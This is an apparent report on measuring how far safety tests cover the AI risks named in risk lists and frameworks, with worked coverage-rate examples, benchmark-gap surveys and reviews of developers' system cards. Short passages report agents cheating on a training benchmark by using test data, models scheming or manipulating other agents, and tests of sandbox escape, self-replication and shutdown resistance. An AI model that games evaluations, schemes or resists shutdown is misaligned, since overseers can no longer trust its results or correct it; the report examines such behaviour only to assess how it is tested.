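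A less obvious problem is that weights can depend on how much test data exists. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) weights road conditions for tests of pedestrian detection by how severe a missed hazard would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard detection is and how likely good average results are to make people overconfident. Hüger describes the weights as scores for ranking images, not as probabilities. Glare and motion blur got lower weights partly because few of the 1,000 available images were thought to show them. If an auditor did the same with AI risks, the risks with the least test data would count the least, and the weighted rate would hide gaps in coverage.

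A high weight can't make up for a shortage of images. The darkness category had the second-highest weight, but only two of the 1,000 images qualified, so no selection rule could produce a meaningful test. Hüger reports this and leaves darkness out of the detailed results.

Hüger's main comparison also shows how using the same weights to choose tests and to score them can inflate the result. Images chosen by weight revealed a missed pedestrian in a risky condition 98.5% of the time, compared with 34% for images chosen at random. But only 366 of the 1,000 images showed any of the risky conditions, so random selection could hardly have scored much above 37%. Most of the gain comes from choosing and scoring the images by the same list of conditions. Likewise, a developer that sets its own severity weights and then tests the risks it weighted most heavily will get a high weighted rate, so someone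 else should set the weights before testing starts.

### Counting by mechanism

Counting mechanisms instead of risks lowers the rate again. The 12 risks have 30 mechanisms in total, and tests that meet the "run on release" standard cover six of them, or 20%. R5 counts as fully covered in the basic rate, although nobody has tested two of its four mechanisms (the empty slots described earlier).

This rate gives more weight to risks that somebody has analysed in detail. R1, R2 and R3 account for 12 of the 30 mechanisms, so they have 40% of the influence on the result. The alternative is to calculate the share of mechanisms tested within each of the 12 risks and average those shares, which gives 23%. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) made a similar choice in *Bench-2-CoP* between pooling all questions and averaging across benchmarks. Both versions are useful only if the auditor has divided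 every risk into mechanisms with similar care.

### How merging changes the result

Suppose the developer merges the seven risks on its list that have no result for the released version into one category, "societal risks". The list then has six rows, five of which have a result, so coverage rises from 5/12 (42%) to 5/6 (83%) although nobody has run a new test.

The effect is even larger at the "targeted" standard, where the rate rises from 58% to 100%. The merged category includes R4, which has a targeted test, and one such test is enough for the whole category to count as covered. Evasion of human oversight therefore no longer appears as a gap, even though it has no test of any kind.

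A developer can also raise coverage by splitting risks it has already tested. Dividing R9, R10 and R11 into three tested risks each would produce 18 rows, 11 of them covered, for coverage of 61%.

Weighting can keep merged rows from inflating the coverage rate. If the merged category keeps the combined weight of its seven parts, 25, weighted coverage stays at 31%. If it instead gets a weight of 5, like any other serious risk, weighted coverage rises to 69%. Merged rows should therefore keep their combined weight.

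A developer can also shrink the list by declaring some risks untestable. Removing R12 because no model test could measure the state of online forums raises the rate from 42% to 45%. Removing R3 as well raises it to 50%, though the case for calling R3 untestable is much weaker. Hüger dropped a category for pedestrian crossings because the available software couldn't identify them reliably. That was reasonable in a small demonstration, but in a coverage calculation the category should stay in the denominator, with a note about the other evidence available.

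The remedy for these problems is to freeze the versioned list before anyone looks for tests. When a new version replaces it, the auditor calculates the coverage rate on both for one cycle, because even honest updates change the rate. After a search of recent laws and policies, AIR-BENCH Live added 21 risks, including theft of model weights and violations of children's privacy, to the earlier list of 314. Tests that covered all 314 would cover 94% of the new list, even though the tests were no worse than before.

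Coverage rates based on different lists of risks can't be compared. HarmBench, a set of tests for whether models comply with harmful requests, covers all seven of its own categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* compared it with 45 categories drawn from laws and company policies and found that it covered 12, or 27%. A company that documents four risks and tests all four has a rate of 100%, while the company in the example tests five of its 12 and has a rate of 42%. Ranking the two by coverage would reward the first company for documenting fewer risks.

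### When coders disagree

Two coders who apply the same standard may still fill in the matrix differently. Suppose the first coder made the decisions in the matrix above. The second coder rejects the test for R2 because it ran on a near-final version of the model, but accepts the test for R4 because the "earlier version" differs from the released model only in its interface.

Both coders count five risks as covered, so both report 42% coverage. Their weighted rates also match, at 31%. Anyone who compared only the totals would conclude that the coders agreed completely.

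A range shows the coders' disagreement. Its lower end counts only the risks that both coders accept, and its upper end counts those that either accepts. Here the range is four to six risks, or 33% to 50%. The weighted range is wider, 17% to 44%, because both disputed risks have a weight of 5. The auditor should give the range and name the disputed rows, since a reader may be able to settle a question about model versions that the coders couldn't. The range is not a confidence interval, because the 12 risks are the whole list rather than a sample, and the uncertainty comes entirely from judgment.

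### Tests without a documented risk

The calculation so far traces forward, from risks to tests, but engineering software usually reports both directions. MathWorks, for example, defines one metric for the percentage of requirements linked to at least one test (*Requirements with Tests in Project*) and another for the percentage of tests linked to at least one requirement (*Tests with Requirements in Project*).

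If the developer in the example reports 13 tests and nine of them appear in the matrix, the backward rate is 9/13, or 69%. Developers run many tests to show that a model is useful, so a low backward rate isn't a fault in itself. The individual tests are more informative than the rate.

| Test with no link | What the auditor finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming problems | They measure usefulness | Label the test and leave it unlinked |
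| Agreement with users' false beliefs | The developer evidently worries about this risk but has not documented it | Propose the risk for the next version of the list |
| Prompts seeking false voting information | An older policy named the risk and the current one does not | Ask whether the developer dropped it deliberately |
| Leakage between customers' accounts | The test belongs to R5, but the result was in a separate security report | Add the missing link |

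If the last of these tests meets the "run on release" standard, coverage by mechanism rises from six of 30 to seven, but the basic rate stays at 42% because R5 already counted toward it.

The test of agreement with false beliefs is the most informative, because it is evidence from the developer's own work that its list is incomplete. The developer may also be tempted to add that risk to its list straight away, which would raise the rate to 6/13, or 46%, because the risk already has a test. A company with many unlinked tests could raise its coverage considerably just by documenting the risks it already tests. This would improve the documents, but it would not close any gaps in testing.

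### Whether to publish a rate at all

Many of these changes raise the rate without improving the tests, which is a reasonable argument for publishing only the matrix. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's and Campbell's laws, which hold that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score on it. With the unweighted rate, a developer gains as much from an easy test for R12 as from a difficult one for R3.

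Srivastava goes further and refuses to combine evidence into any score. The method sorts evidence into 13 categories that assessors never add or weight, so strong evidence in one category can't make up for missing evidence in another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also reports coverage by category, rating it, for example, as high for privacy risks and low for risks from an agent's environment. Copeland, too, prefers a qualitative description of coverage to a percentage.

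But withholding the rate doesn't prevent gaming, because merging or splitting entries in the list affects the matrix as much as the rate. Most people also won't read a matrix with 335 rows, and a journalist who receives one will probably count the filled rows and publish a percentage anyway, without naming the standard.

Giving readers access to the details behind a score is also not enough to make its limits clear. The dashboard built by Emmerson and colleagues lets users open each risk score to see the benchmarks beneath it. Users can also switch from average results to each item's worst result, which lowers the scores of the 18 models by 14 to 37 points. Of 21 people who explored the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the scores represent, but only 10 said they understood what the scores do not represent. The survey is small and relies on self-reports.

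A better compromise is to replace the single rate with a table small enough to read, and publish it with the full matrix. For the example, the table would look like this.

| Severity | Risks | Named | Targeted | Run on release | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Low | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The zero in the top row is probably the most important finding in the example. It means that outsiders can't repeat a test for any of the four most serious risks, which a reader couldn't tell from the 42% or 31% figures.

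A single rate is safer inside a company, where the same team applies the same standard to the same list every month. Creel's *Test Procedure Maturity* describes a similar measure for ordinary software, a weekly count of the requirements that have test steps and verification criteria. When some requirements fell behind schedule, the project assigned another expert to them. For that purpose, knowing which rows lower the rate matters much more than knowing whether 42% is high or low.

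## How often a named risk has no public test

The example of 12 risks was fictional, but several research groups have made similar counts for real lists. They ask whether anyone has published a test for each risk, regardless of whose model it might apply to. The "run on release" standard doesn't apply to that question, so these studies can show at most that a public test exists and measures the right thing. Depending on the study, between two thirds and all of the listed risks have a test. Many of the remaining gaps are inside broad categories that look covered.

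### Early counts

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and the system cards of major models, and invited submissions through a public form. They kept more than 200 evaluations, published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023, that had already been applied to a generative AI system. Some are expert probing rather than data sets with a scoring rule, so not all are executable tests. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, assigned each evaluation to one of six broad risk areas, such as misinformation or malicious use. They also recorded the kind of output it examined and whether it considered the model alone, people using it, or society as a whole.

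All six areas had evaluations of text (100% coverage), but there were only four evaluations of audio across all areas and none of video (0% coverage). Rauh and colleagues also found few evaluations of malicious use, threats to human autonomy, and socioeconomic harm. Most evaluations in the collection tested a model's outputs in isolation.

An evaluation counted if it belonged to a risk area, which is roughly the "named" standard. By that standard, a risk area can have many evaluations that test only a narrow part of it. Of the 95 evaluations of "representation and toxicity", 23% measured bias through associations between gender and occupation. Two influential ones, Winogender and WinoBias, began as tests of whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted them as general tests of social bias, although they do not measure bias by age, religion or disability.

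*AIR-Bench 2024* used a finer list, the 45 mid-level categories of the AIR 2024 taxonomy, and matched the categories of three well-regarded benchmarks to it. HarmBench covered 12 of the 45. HEx-PHI, which draws on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, covered 23 (51%), and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older benchmarks, covered 32 (71%). For 21 of the 45 categories, at most one of the three benchmarks had any test.

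At least eight categories were missing from all three benchmarks, including automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity and discrimination against protected groups. Together, the benchmarks covered 32 to 37 categories (71% to 82%). But a missing category may still have a test elsewhere. For example, researchers had been using BBQ to probe models for social stereotypes since 2022. This comparison also used the "named" standard, since it matched categories and not individual prompts.

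### Writing a test for every risk

*AIR-Bench 2024* then created prompts for all 314 risks at the taxonomy's lowest level. Language models drafted prompts for each risk, and human experts revised them, usually two or three times. The revised prompts served as examples for the next round of drafting, until each risk had five to ten good ones. For automated lending, a bare instruction to determine a client's eligibility became a request about a named client who wants $50,000 and has a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000.

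GPT-4o rewrote these prompts in uncommon dialects and with appeals to authority, and experts checked the results. The finished benchmark has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per risk. GPT-4o also graded the answers, using separate instructions for each risk. A refusal scores 1, an ambiguous answer 0.5 and a helpful one 0. Its grades closely matched those of human graders, with a kappa of 0.86.

One team thus raised coverage of this list to 100% by the "named" standard. It is much less clear whether all 314 tests are "targeted", because they all measure refusal. Measuring refusal suits risks in which a user asks for something harmful, but it suits discrimination less well. A model could refuse to reject job applicants by religion and still rank their CVs unfairly when a manager asks for an ordinary shortlist. In the lending example, a refusal shows that the model declined to decide, but not whether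 its decisions would have been fair.

### Requirements and risks from EU rules

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the duties in the EU's AI Act into 18 technical requirements for language models and looked for existing benchmarks that reflect each one. They linked 12 of the 18 (67%) to benchmarks.

Three of the other six are documents: a general description of the model, a summary of its risks and a summary of its evaluations. The fourth, environmental impact, has a form that collects details of the training hardware and estimates the energy used. The last two, corrigibility and explainability, have no benchmark because researchers have no accepted way to measure them. Without the three documents, which are not risks, the share with a benchmark rises to 12 of 15, or 80%.

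In the passage of the Act behind this requirement, "corrigibility" refers to how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome of an AI system's decision, such as a refused loan. AI safety researchers usually use the word to mean that a model lets people correct it or shut it down. A test of shutdown resistance would therefore not fill this row.

The count excludes human oversight, the first of the Act's ethical principles. Guldimann and colleagues judged that this principle applies to how people deploy a system and imposes no technical requirement on the model. Human oversight therefore has no row, and a missing test for it can't lower the 67%.

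The 12 filled rows also vary in quality. On user privacy, all 12 models tested got perfect scores, which Guldimann and colleagues attribute to current benchmarks being weak at detecting memorised data. For interpretability, they measured how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. I would place most of the links at "targeted", but the privacy and interpretability links at "named".

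*VERA*, the dashboard that uses the same 18 requirements, still sends corrigibility and explainability to human reviewers in 2026. It adds a measurement for environmental impact, but this covers the electricity used to run the tests, whereas the form in COMPL-AI concerns training.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) reviews tests for the four default risks in the EU's Code of Practice. It is an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It gives examples and an expert's judgement of each field, but it is not based on a systematic search and does not report a coverage rate.

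| Risk | State of testing, according to Vanschoren | One example | What the example concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | "Quite mature" | CyberSecEval | Hacking skills and related weaknesses |
| CBRN | Several efforts under way | RAND's work on biology benchmarks | Biological knowledge |
| Harmful manipulation | Early | MakeMePay | Whether one AI can persuade another to send it money |
| Loss of control | Early | METR's time horizon | The length of task an agent can complete half the time |

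All four risks have a test at the "named" standard. The loss-of-control entry would probably fail the "targeted" standard, because an agent that can work alone for many hours doesn't necessarily resist control. The manipulation example is debatable too, since persuading another AI may be easier or harder than persuading a person.

### Agents, and what a filled category can hide

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a survey from May 2026, has the most detailed recent count. The researchers searched the literature from January to March and found 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave when they can use tools, run code or otherwise act. Each benchmark had to come with data, code or a method detailed enough to reproduce. One researcher read every paper and marked which of ten risk categories each benchmark was designed to test and which it only touched on.

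Three language models then looked for errors in the coding. They suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells, but the researchers warn that this probably overstates reliability, since the models were reviewing an existing answer. No second person coded the matrix independently.

Nine of the ten categories have at least one benchmark designed for them. The exception is robustness, which includes whether an agent stays safe when somebody rephrases a request. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness but weren't designed for it, and counting them would raise coverage from 90% to 100%. Some of the other nine categories have large gaps in coverage.

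| Category | Benchmarks designed for it | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | Cascading failures in production |
| Memory and stored state | 7 | Safety instructions lost when software shortens an agent's history |
| Effects on the agent's surroundings | 3 | Most harms outside simulated households |
| Robustness | 0 | Errors that build up over a long plan, among others |

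The multi-agent category has the most benchmarks, with nine. They cover risks such as collusion, leaks of private data and agents that an attacker has taken over. All nine run in isolated environments with a limited set of tools, and none tests cascading failures in systems that people use for real work.

In a cascading failure, one agent makes a mistake and the next accepts it as valid input. Suppose a purchasing agent misreads an order for 100 chairs as 1,000. A second agent books warehouse space and a third pays the supplier, each doing its own job correctly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists reliance on a single model as a risk factor, because agents built on the same model tend to share its blind spots. An agent that passes every test of collusion could still take part in this failure, since it involves no collusion.

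Researchers have since tested part of this. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes experiments with chains of two to seven agents, in which some chains began with a planted factual error. The researchers tracked whether each later agent corrected, preserved, weakened or amplified false claims. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (November 2026) presents a method that uses measurements of how each agent responds to errors to predict how far they will spread. Both papers only partly fill the gap, because an experiment can't show how often such errors occur in live systems or whether the staff and software around the agents catch them.

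The gap in the memory category closed faster. When an agent's working history grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, a process called *context compaction*. If the summary omits an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", the agent may carry on without it. The survey found no benchmark for this, but in June *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) introduced one called ConstraintRot. Compliance fell 8.3 times as much for an organisation's own policies as for basic safety norms. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) added a second benchmark in August.

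In October, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reported that, in real coding sessions, compaction removed instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as instructions about what to build. Yet it barely changed the scores of models with long memories on ordinary task benchmarks, so those scores gave little reason to suspect a problem. An auditor who used the May survey in July would have reported a gap that no longer existed. Any claim that a test is missing therefore needs to include the date of the search.

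Two tests in the same category can also give opposite results. The survey tested 12 models on four of the benchmarks, including two for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had a failure rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent.

A result of 100% for each of three leading models is suspicious. The researchers cite consistent results across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces as evidence that the vulnerability is real, but a fault in the shared set-up could produce the same pattern.

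### Loss of control, manipulation and AI research

The same survey found six benchmarks for loss of control, all from 2025 or 2026. RepliBench has 86 tasks related to self-replication, and others test covert sabotage, scheming and resistance to shutdown. Public tests therefore exist for some of the abilities that had no questions in *Bench-2-CoP*, whose six benchmarks were mostly exams and puzzles.

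Still, all six run in isolated environments, and only one had passed peer review by early 2026. Their results may also depend heavily on details of the set-up. In one of the six, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, so a result from one set-up might not hold for a slightly different product.

The survey has no category for AI systems that manipulate people, and it places disinformation and social engineering under misuse. One of its privacy benchmarks recorded manipulation by Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.2% of cases, but the tasks involved AI agents working with each other and did not test whether a chatbot can change how people vote.

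AI research, meaning a model's ability to speed up the development of other models, is not a separate entry in the Code's four default risks or the survey's ten categories. Apollo Research (2024) pointed out that some developers' safety frameworks mention it, and described the tests of the time as spot checks that fell well short of covering their risks.

At least one public test now exists. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues PostTrainBench, which measures whether agents can carry out the later stages of training a model with limited computing power. Some agents cheated by training on the test data or downloading a model someone else had already tuned. I know of no count showing how much of the risk such tests cover.

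Outsiders may no longer be able to use some published tests. Solanke's catalogue classes the code repositories of 137 of its 195 safety benchmarks (70%) as stale, and 165 (85%) of the benchmarks are only in English. A benchmark with a stale repository may still work, especially if it is just a fixed list of questions, but one that depends on a discontinued grading model may not. An English test also provides little evidence about the same risk in Hindi. The share of risks with a "repeatable" test is therefore probably lower than the rates in these studies.

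### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Study | List | Tests considered | How the links were made | Result | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauh and colleagues | 6 risk areas | More than 200 evaluations, to December 2023 | Researchers assigned each to an area | 6 of 6 for text, 0 of 6 for video | Named |
| *AIR-Bench 2024*, comparison | 45 categories | 3 chosen benchmarks | Researchers matched categories | 32 of 45 for the broadest benchmark | Named |
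| *AIR-Bench 2024*, new prompts | 314 risks | Its own prompts | Researchers wrote prompts for each risk | 314 of 314 | Named; targeted for some |
| Guldimann and colleagues | 18 requirements | Existing benchmarks, some adapted | Researchers chose tests for each requirement | 12 of 18 | Mostly targeted |
| Vanschoren | 4 systemic risks | Examples | One expert's review | 4 of 4, by counting the examples | Named |
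| *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* | 10 agent risks | 40 benchmarks, to March 2026 | One researcher coded, models flagged errors | 9 of 10 | Between named and targeted |

The four results that resemble a rate for existing tests are 32 of 45, 12 of 18, 4 of 4 and 9 of 10. Their average is 82%, while pooling the rows gives 57 of 77, or 74%. Neither figure describes any real set of risks, because the lists overlap and the studies classify the same risk differently. For example, the *AIR-Bench 2024* comparison counts discrimination as a gap, but Guldimann and colleagues linked bias and fairness to five public tests, all published before that comparison.

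Robustness raises a different problem because the two sources assess different kinds of system. Guldimann and colleagues filled the robustness row with tests of whether a model's answers survive spelling errors, paraphrases and similar changes. The row is empty in the agent survey because no benchmark was designed to test whether an agent's actions stay safe under such changes. Both judgements are reasonable, but averaging them would count robustness as half covered, which is wrong for both chatbots and agents.

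The comparison of only three benchmarks probably reports too many gaps, while the studies with looser linking rules probably report too few. Only five of Yu and colleagues' 210 benchmarks addressed well-documented machine learning failures that safety tests usually don't cover, such as poor performance on data unlike the training set, which is a reason to suspect that undercounting gaps is common. Nobody has measured either error across these studies, so there is no basis for assuming that they cancel out.

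## How far developers test the risks their own documents name

A public test provides no evidence about a particular model until somebody runs it on that model. The developer that named the risk is the obvious party to run the test and report the result in its system card. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens across developers. Several studies have measured something close to it, and one is detailed enough for a rough estimate.

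### What developers report at release

The largest of these studies, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), scored 186 reports on seven kinds of social impact. Developers published these reports when they released a model, from 2018 to September 2025. For each impact, a report gets 0 if it has no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the model can be biased, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 if there is enough detail to interpret the result properly. The criteria differ slightly for environmental impact and financial costs, because developers report these as hardware or resource use.

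Reuel and colleagues print average scores for each quarter. The table combines them into years, weighted by the number of releases.

| Impact | All years (186 releases) | 2022 (17) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025 to September (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
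| Environmental costs | 0.65 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Over the whole period, every impact averaged below 1, the score for a vague mention. Environmental reporting fell furthest, though the 2022 figure is based on only 17 releases. Bias reporting fell less steadily, and its score for the last quarter, 1.09, was the highest since early 2023.

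Some companies have cut back on what they report, though new developers who report little would also lower the average. Meta published detailed bias evaluations with OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only a vague mention with Llama 4. Its environmental reporting, however, got the top score for Llama 4 and the two releases before it.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who work for model developers, on condition of anonymity. One, at a for-profit company, described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. A non-profit developer rents its computing power, and some providers won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes the environmental impact hard to work out. Outsiders reading the developers' reports would not be able to tell which of these reasons explained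 an omission.

Third-party evaluations averaged 2.62 for detail, against 0.72 for developers' own reporting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, whose reports scored 0 for everything they left out. The researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each impact, so a paper with no evaluation would rarely have entered the sample. The 2026 version of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* extends the outside evidence to 248 sources and also concludes that outsiders cover bias, harmful content and unequal performance more rigorously than developers do. Outsiders can't evaluate moderators' working conditions or a company's costs as rigorously, because only the developer has the data.

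### A rough rate for two companies

The seven impacts come from an academic taxonomy, not the developers' own lists, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that a developer failed to test a risk it had named. A score of 1 comes much closer to meaning that, because it covers reports in which a developer names a risk, or says it checked for one, but gives no result.

Reuel and colleagues print the individual scores for 13 Google releases and seven Meta releases. In the counts below, calculated from these scores, any score of 1 or more counts as a named risk, and any score of 2 or more counts as a named risk with a published result. The counts exclude environmental and financial costs because those have different criteria.

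| Releases | Named risks | With a published result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, GLaM to Gemini 2.5 | 38 | 28 | 74% |
| Meta, OPT to Llama 2 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Meta, Llama 3 to Llama 4 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Total | 53 | 37 | 70% |

By this count, about three in ten named risks had no published result. The figure is only a rough indication, because Reuel and colleagues chose these two companies to illustrate a decline in reporting, and several of the releases are closely related, such as the two sizes of Flan-T5.

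A company can also raise its rate by not naming risks it hasn't tested. Llama 3.3 contributes only one named risk, a vague mention of sensitive content. If Meta had left that out too, its recent rate would have risen from 3/9 to 3/8. A company that names no risks drops out of the calculation. The researchers have released their full data set, so somebody could fairly easily repeat the count for all 186 reports.

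### Tests of models and tests of agents

The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. That leaves about 166 from outside, or a little over two per card. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and in some cases the developer helps to fund them.

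The 68% shows how much of the published evidence depends on the developer's own work. The count can't give a coverage rate, because it leaves out risks that nobody tested. Outsiders may still be able to repeat an "internal" test, since a company can run a public benchmark on its own computers.

Developers publish far less evidence for products built on top of a model. The AI Agent Index covers 30 prominent agents, using information available up to the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party testing results for 23. Of the 13 agents with what the researchers consider frontier levels of autonomy, only four had any published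 safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Most of the missing information is about safety. The researchers found no public information for 198 (15%) of the Index's 1,350 fields. Among safety-related fields, they found none for 43% of those covering chat agents, 63% for business agents and 64% for agents that browse the web. Developers documented vulnerability to prompt injection for only two agents.

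Leon Staufer, who led the update, says many developers concentrate on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent. The model's test results are relevant to the agent, but they don't cover the risks that its tools, memory and permissions add, such as the leaks between customers described earlier.

### Comparing companies

For the Winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute listed the tests that eight companies had reported for one model each. It grouped the tests under four headings: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, autonomous AI research, and scheming or misalignment. Of the 32 combinations of company and risk, 17 (53%) have at least a mention of testing.

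| Company and model | Headings with some testing reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 4 of 4 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 4 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 0 of 4 |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | 0 of 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | 0 of 4 |

The 53% figure describes none of these companies well, since three have every heading filled and three have none. It also measures coverage of an outside list of risks, not of risks the companies named themselves. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had still published no safety framework in June 2026, so a count based on their own documents would find no untested risks and make them look better than the outside list does.

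For the Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), expert reviewers graded each company's risk assessment on six indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people to do harm, and testing by outsiders before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+, xAI a D-, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each got an F. The index criticises xAI for having no data on AI research capabilities, a heading that was also empty in the winter.

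These grades combine whether a test exists, how well the company ran it and whether anyone independent checked it, and each reviewer chose how to weight these factors. The grades are reasonable evidence about which companies take testing seriously, but a reader can't convert a C+ into a share of risks tested.

### A small trace of three developers

None of these studies starts with the risks each developer says it tracks and looks for tests of each one. The table below is this report's own attempt to do that for three companies, not a published finding.

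For Anthropic, the framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, with the changes listed in the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). The model is Mythos 5.2, from November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Details of the model's card come from *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a writer who regularly reviews these cards.

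For OpenAI, the framework is the Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 revision the company announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The tests are those under the headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), and the ratings come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

The Google rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and rely on the Winter 2025 comparison. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4, so these rows do not show how it tests now.

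| Developer and model | Tracked risk | Tests reported | Verdict against the company's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Biological and chemical weapons | Include exercises in which teams work on set scenarios with the model | Below the second threshold, CB-2 |
| | Automated AI research | Include a report by the evaluator METR | Below the threshold |
| | Misalignment | Include behavioural audits, sandbox escapes and UK government tests | Risk is "low" |
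| | Cyber attacks | A separate chapter of tests | Outside the chapter on the policy's thresholds |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological and chemical | Tests for the High and Critical levels | High |
| | Cybersecurity | Tests for the Critical level | Critical |
| | AI self-improvement | Tests for the High level | High |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions | Below the threshold |
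| | Cybersecurity | Hacking challenges | Below the threshold, but past an early-warning line |
| | Machine learning research | Five tasks from RE-Bench | Below the threshold |
| | Deceptive alignment | Tests of stealth and situational awareness | Below the threshold |

Every row has a test, so all three companies have 100% coverage at the "named" standard. That is less impressive than it sounds, because each company chose its own short list of risks. The gaps are within rows, where a test covers only part of the listed risk.

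Thresholds are the main weakness. In one biological exercise with Mythos 5.2, participants worked on either a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) scenario or a rare-earth one. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the card, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

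Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have triggered it. The complaint seems right, because three plausible measures moved in the worrying direction or stayed low, and the published figures don't show how much each should count. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly ask Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make theirs measurable.

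The verdict on automated AI research is more disputed. A few days before Anthropic published the card, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated this threshold as crossed. Anthropic had also changed the threshold's wording by August, so an auditor needs to check the two wordings against each other before comparing this verdict with one from early 2026.

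Cyber attacks are an unusual case because they can have many tests and still have no threshold. In 2025, Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on public benchmarks, 23 private hacking challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Its policy had no formal cyber threshold at any level, so none of these tests would have met the "run on release" standard. The chapter order of the Mythos 5.2 card suggests that cyber attacks may still be outside the policy's thresholds.

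OpenAI's layout is easier to audit in one respect, because its card separates the tests used to decide on a level from "additional informational assessments". Some of the biological tests are openly experimental, such as Bio-Probe, which OpenAI labels internal and exploratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of this test, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. An auditor who linked Bio-Probe to "biological weapons" as a test with a threshold would credit OpenAI with more than it claimed.

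The headings also suggest a possible gap in the tests for self-improvement. OpenAI has a group of tests for the Critical level in biology and another in cybersecurity, but for self-improvement only High has its own group. GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached High, so Critical is the level that matters next. The informational assessments may well be relevant to it, but OpenAI doesn't label them as tests for that level.

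Testing was also uneven within some of the comparison's broad risk categories. Under "biological and chemical", Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only for biological risk, and no one outside the company evaluated chemical risk. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, but for radiological and nuclear weapons the comparison lists only open-ended questions that experts assessed qualitatively.

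### What happens to tests when a framework changes

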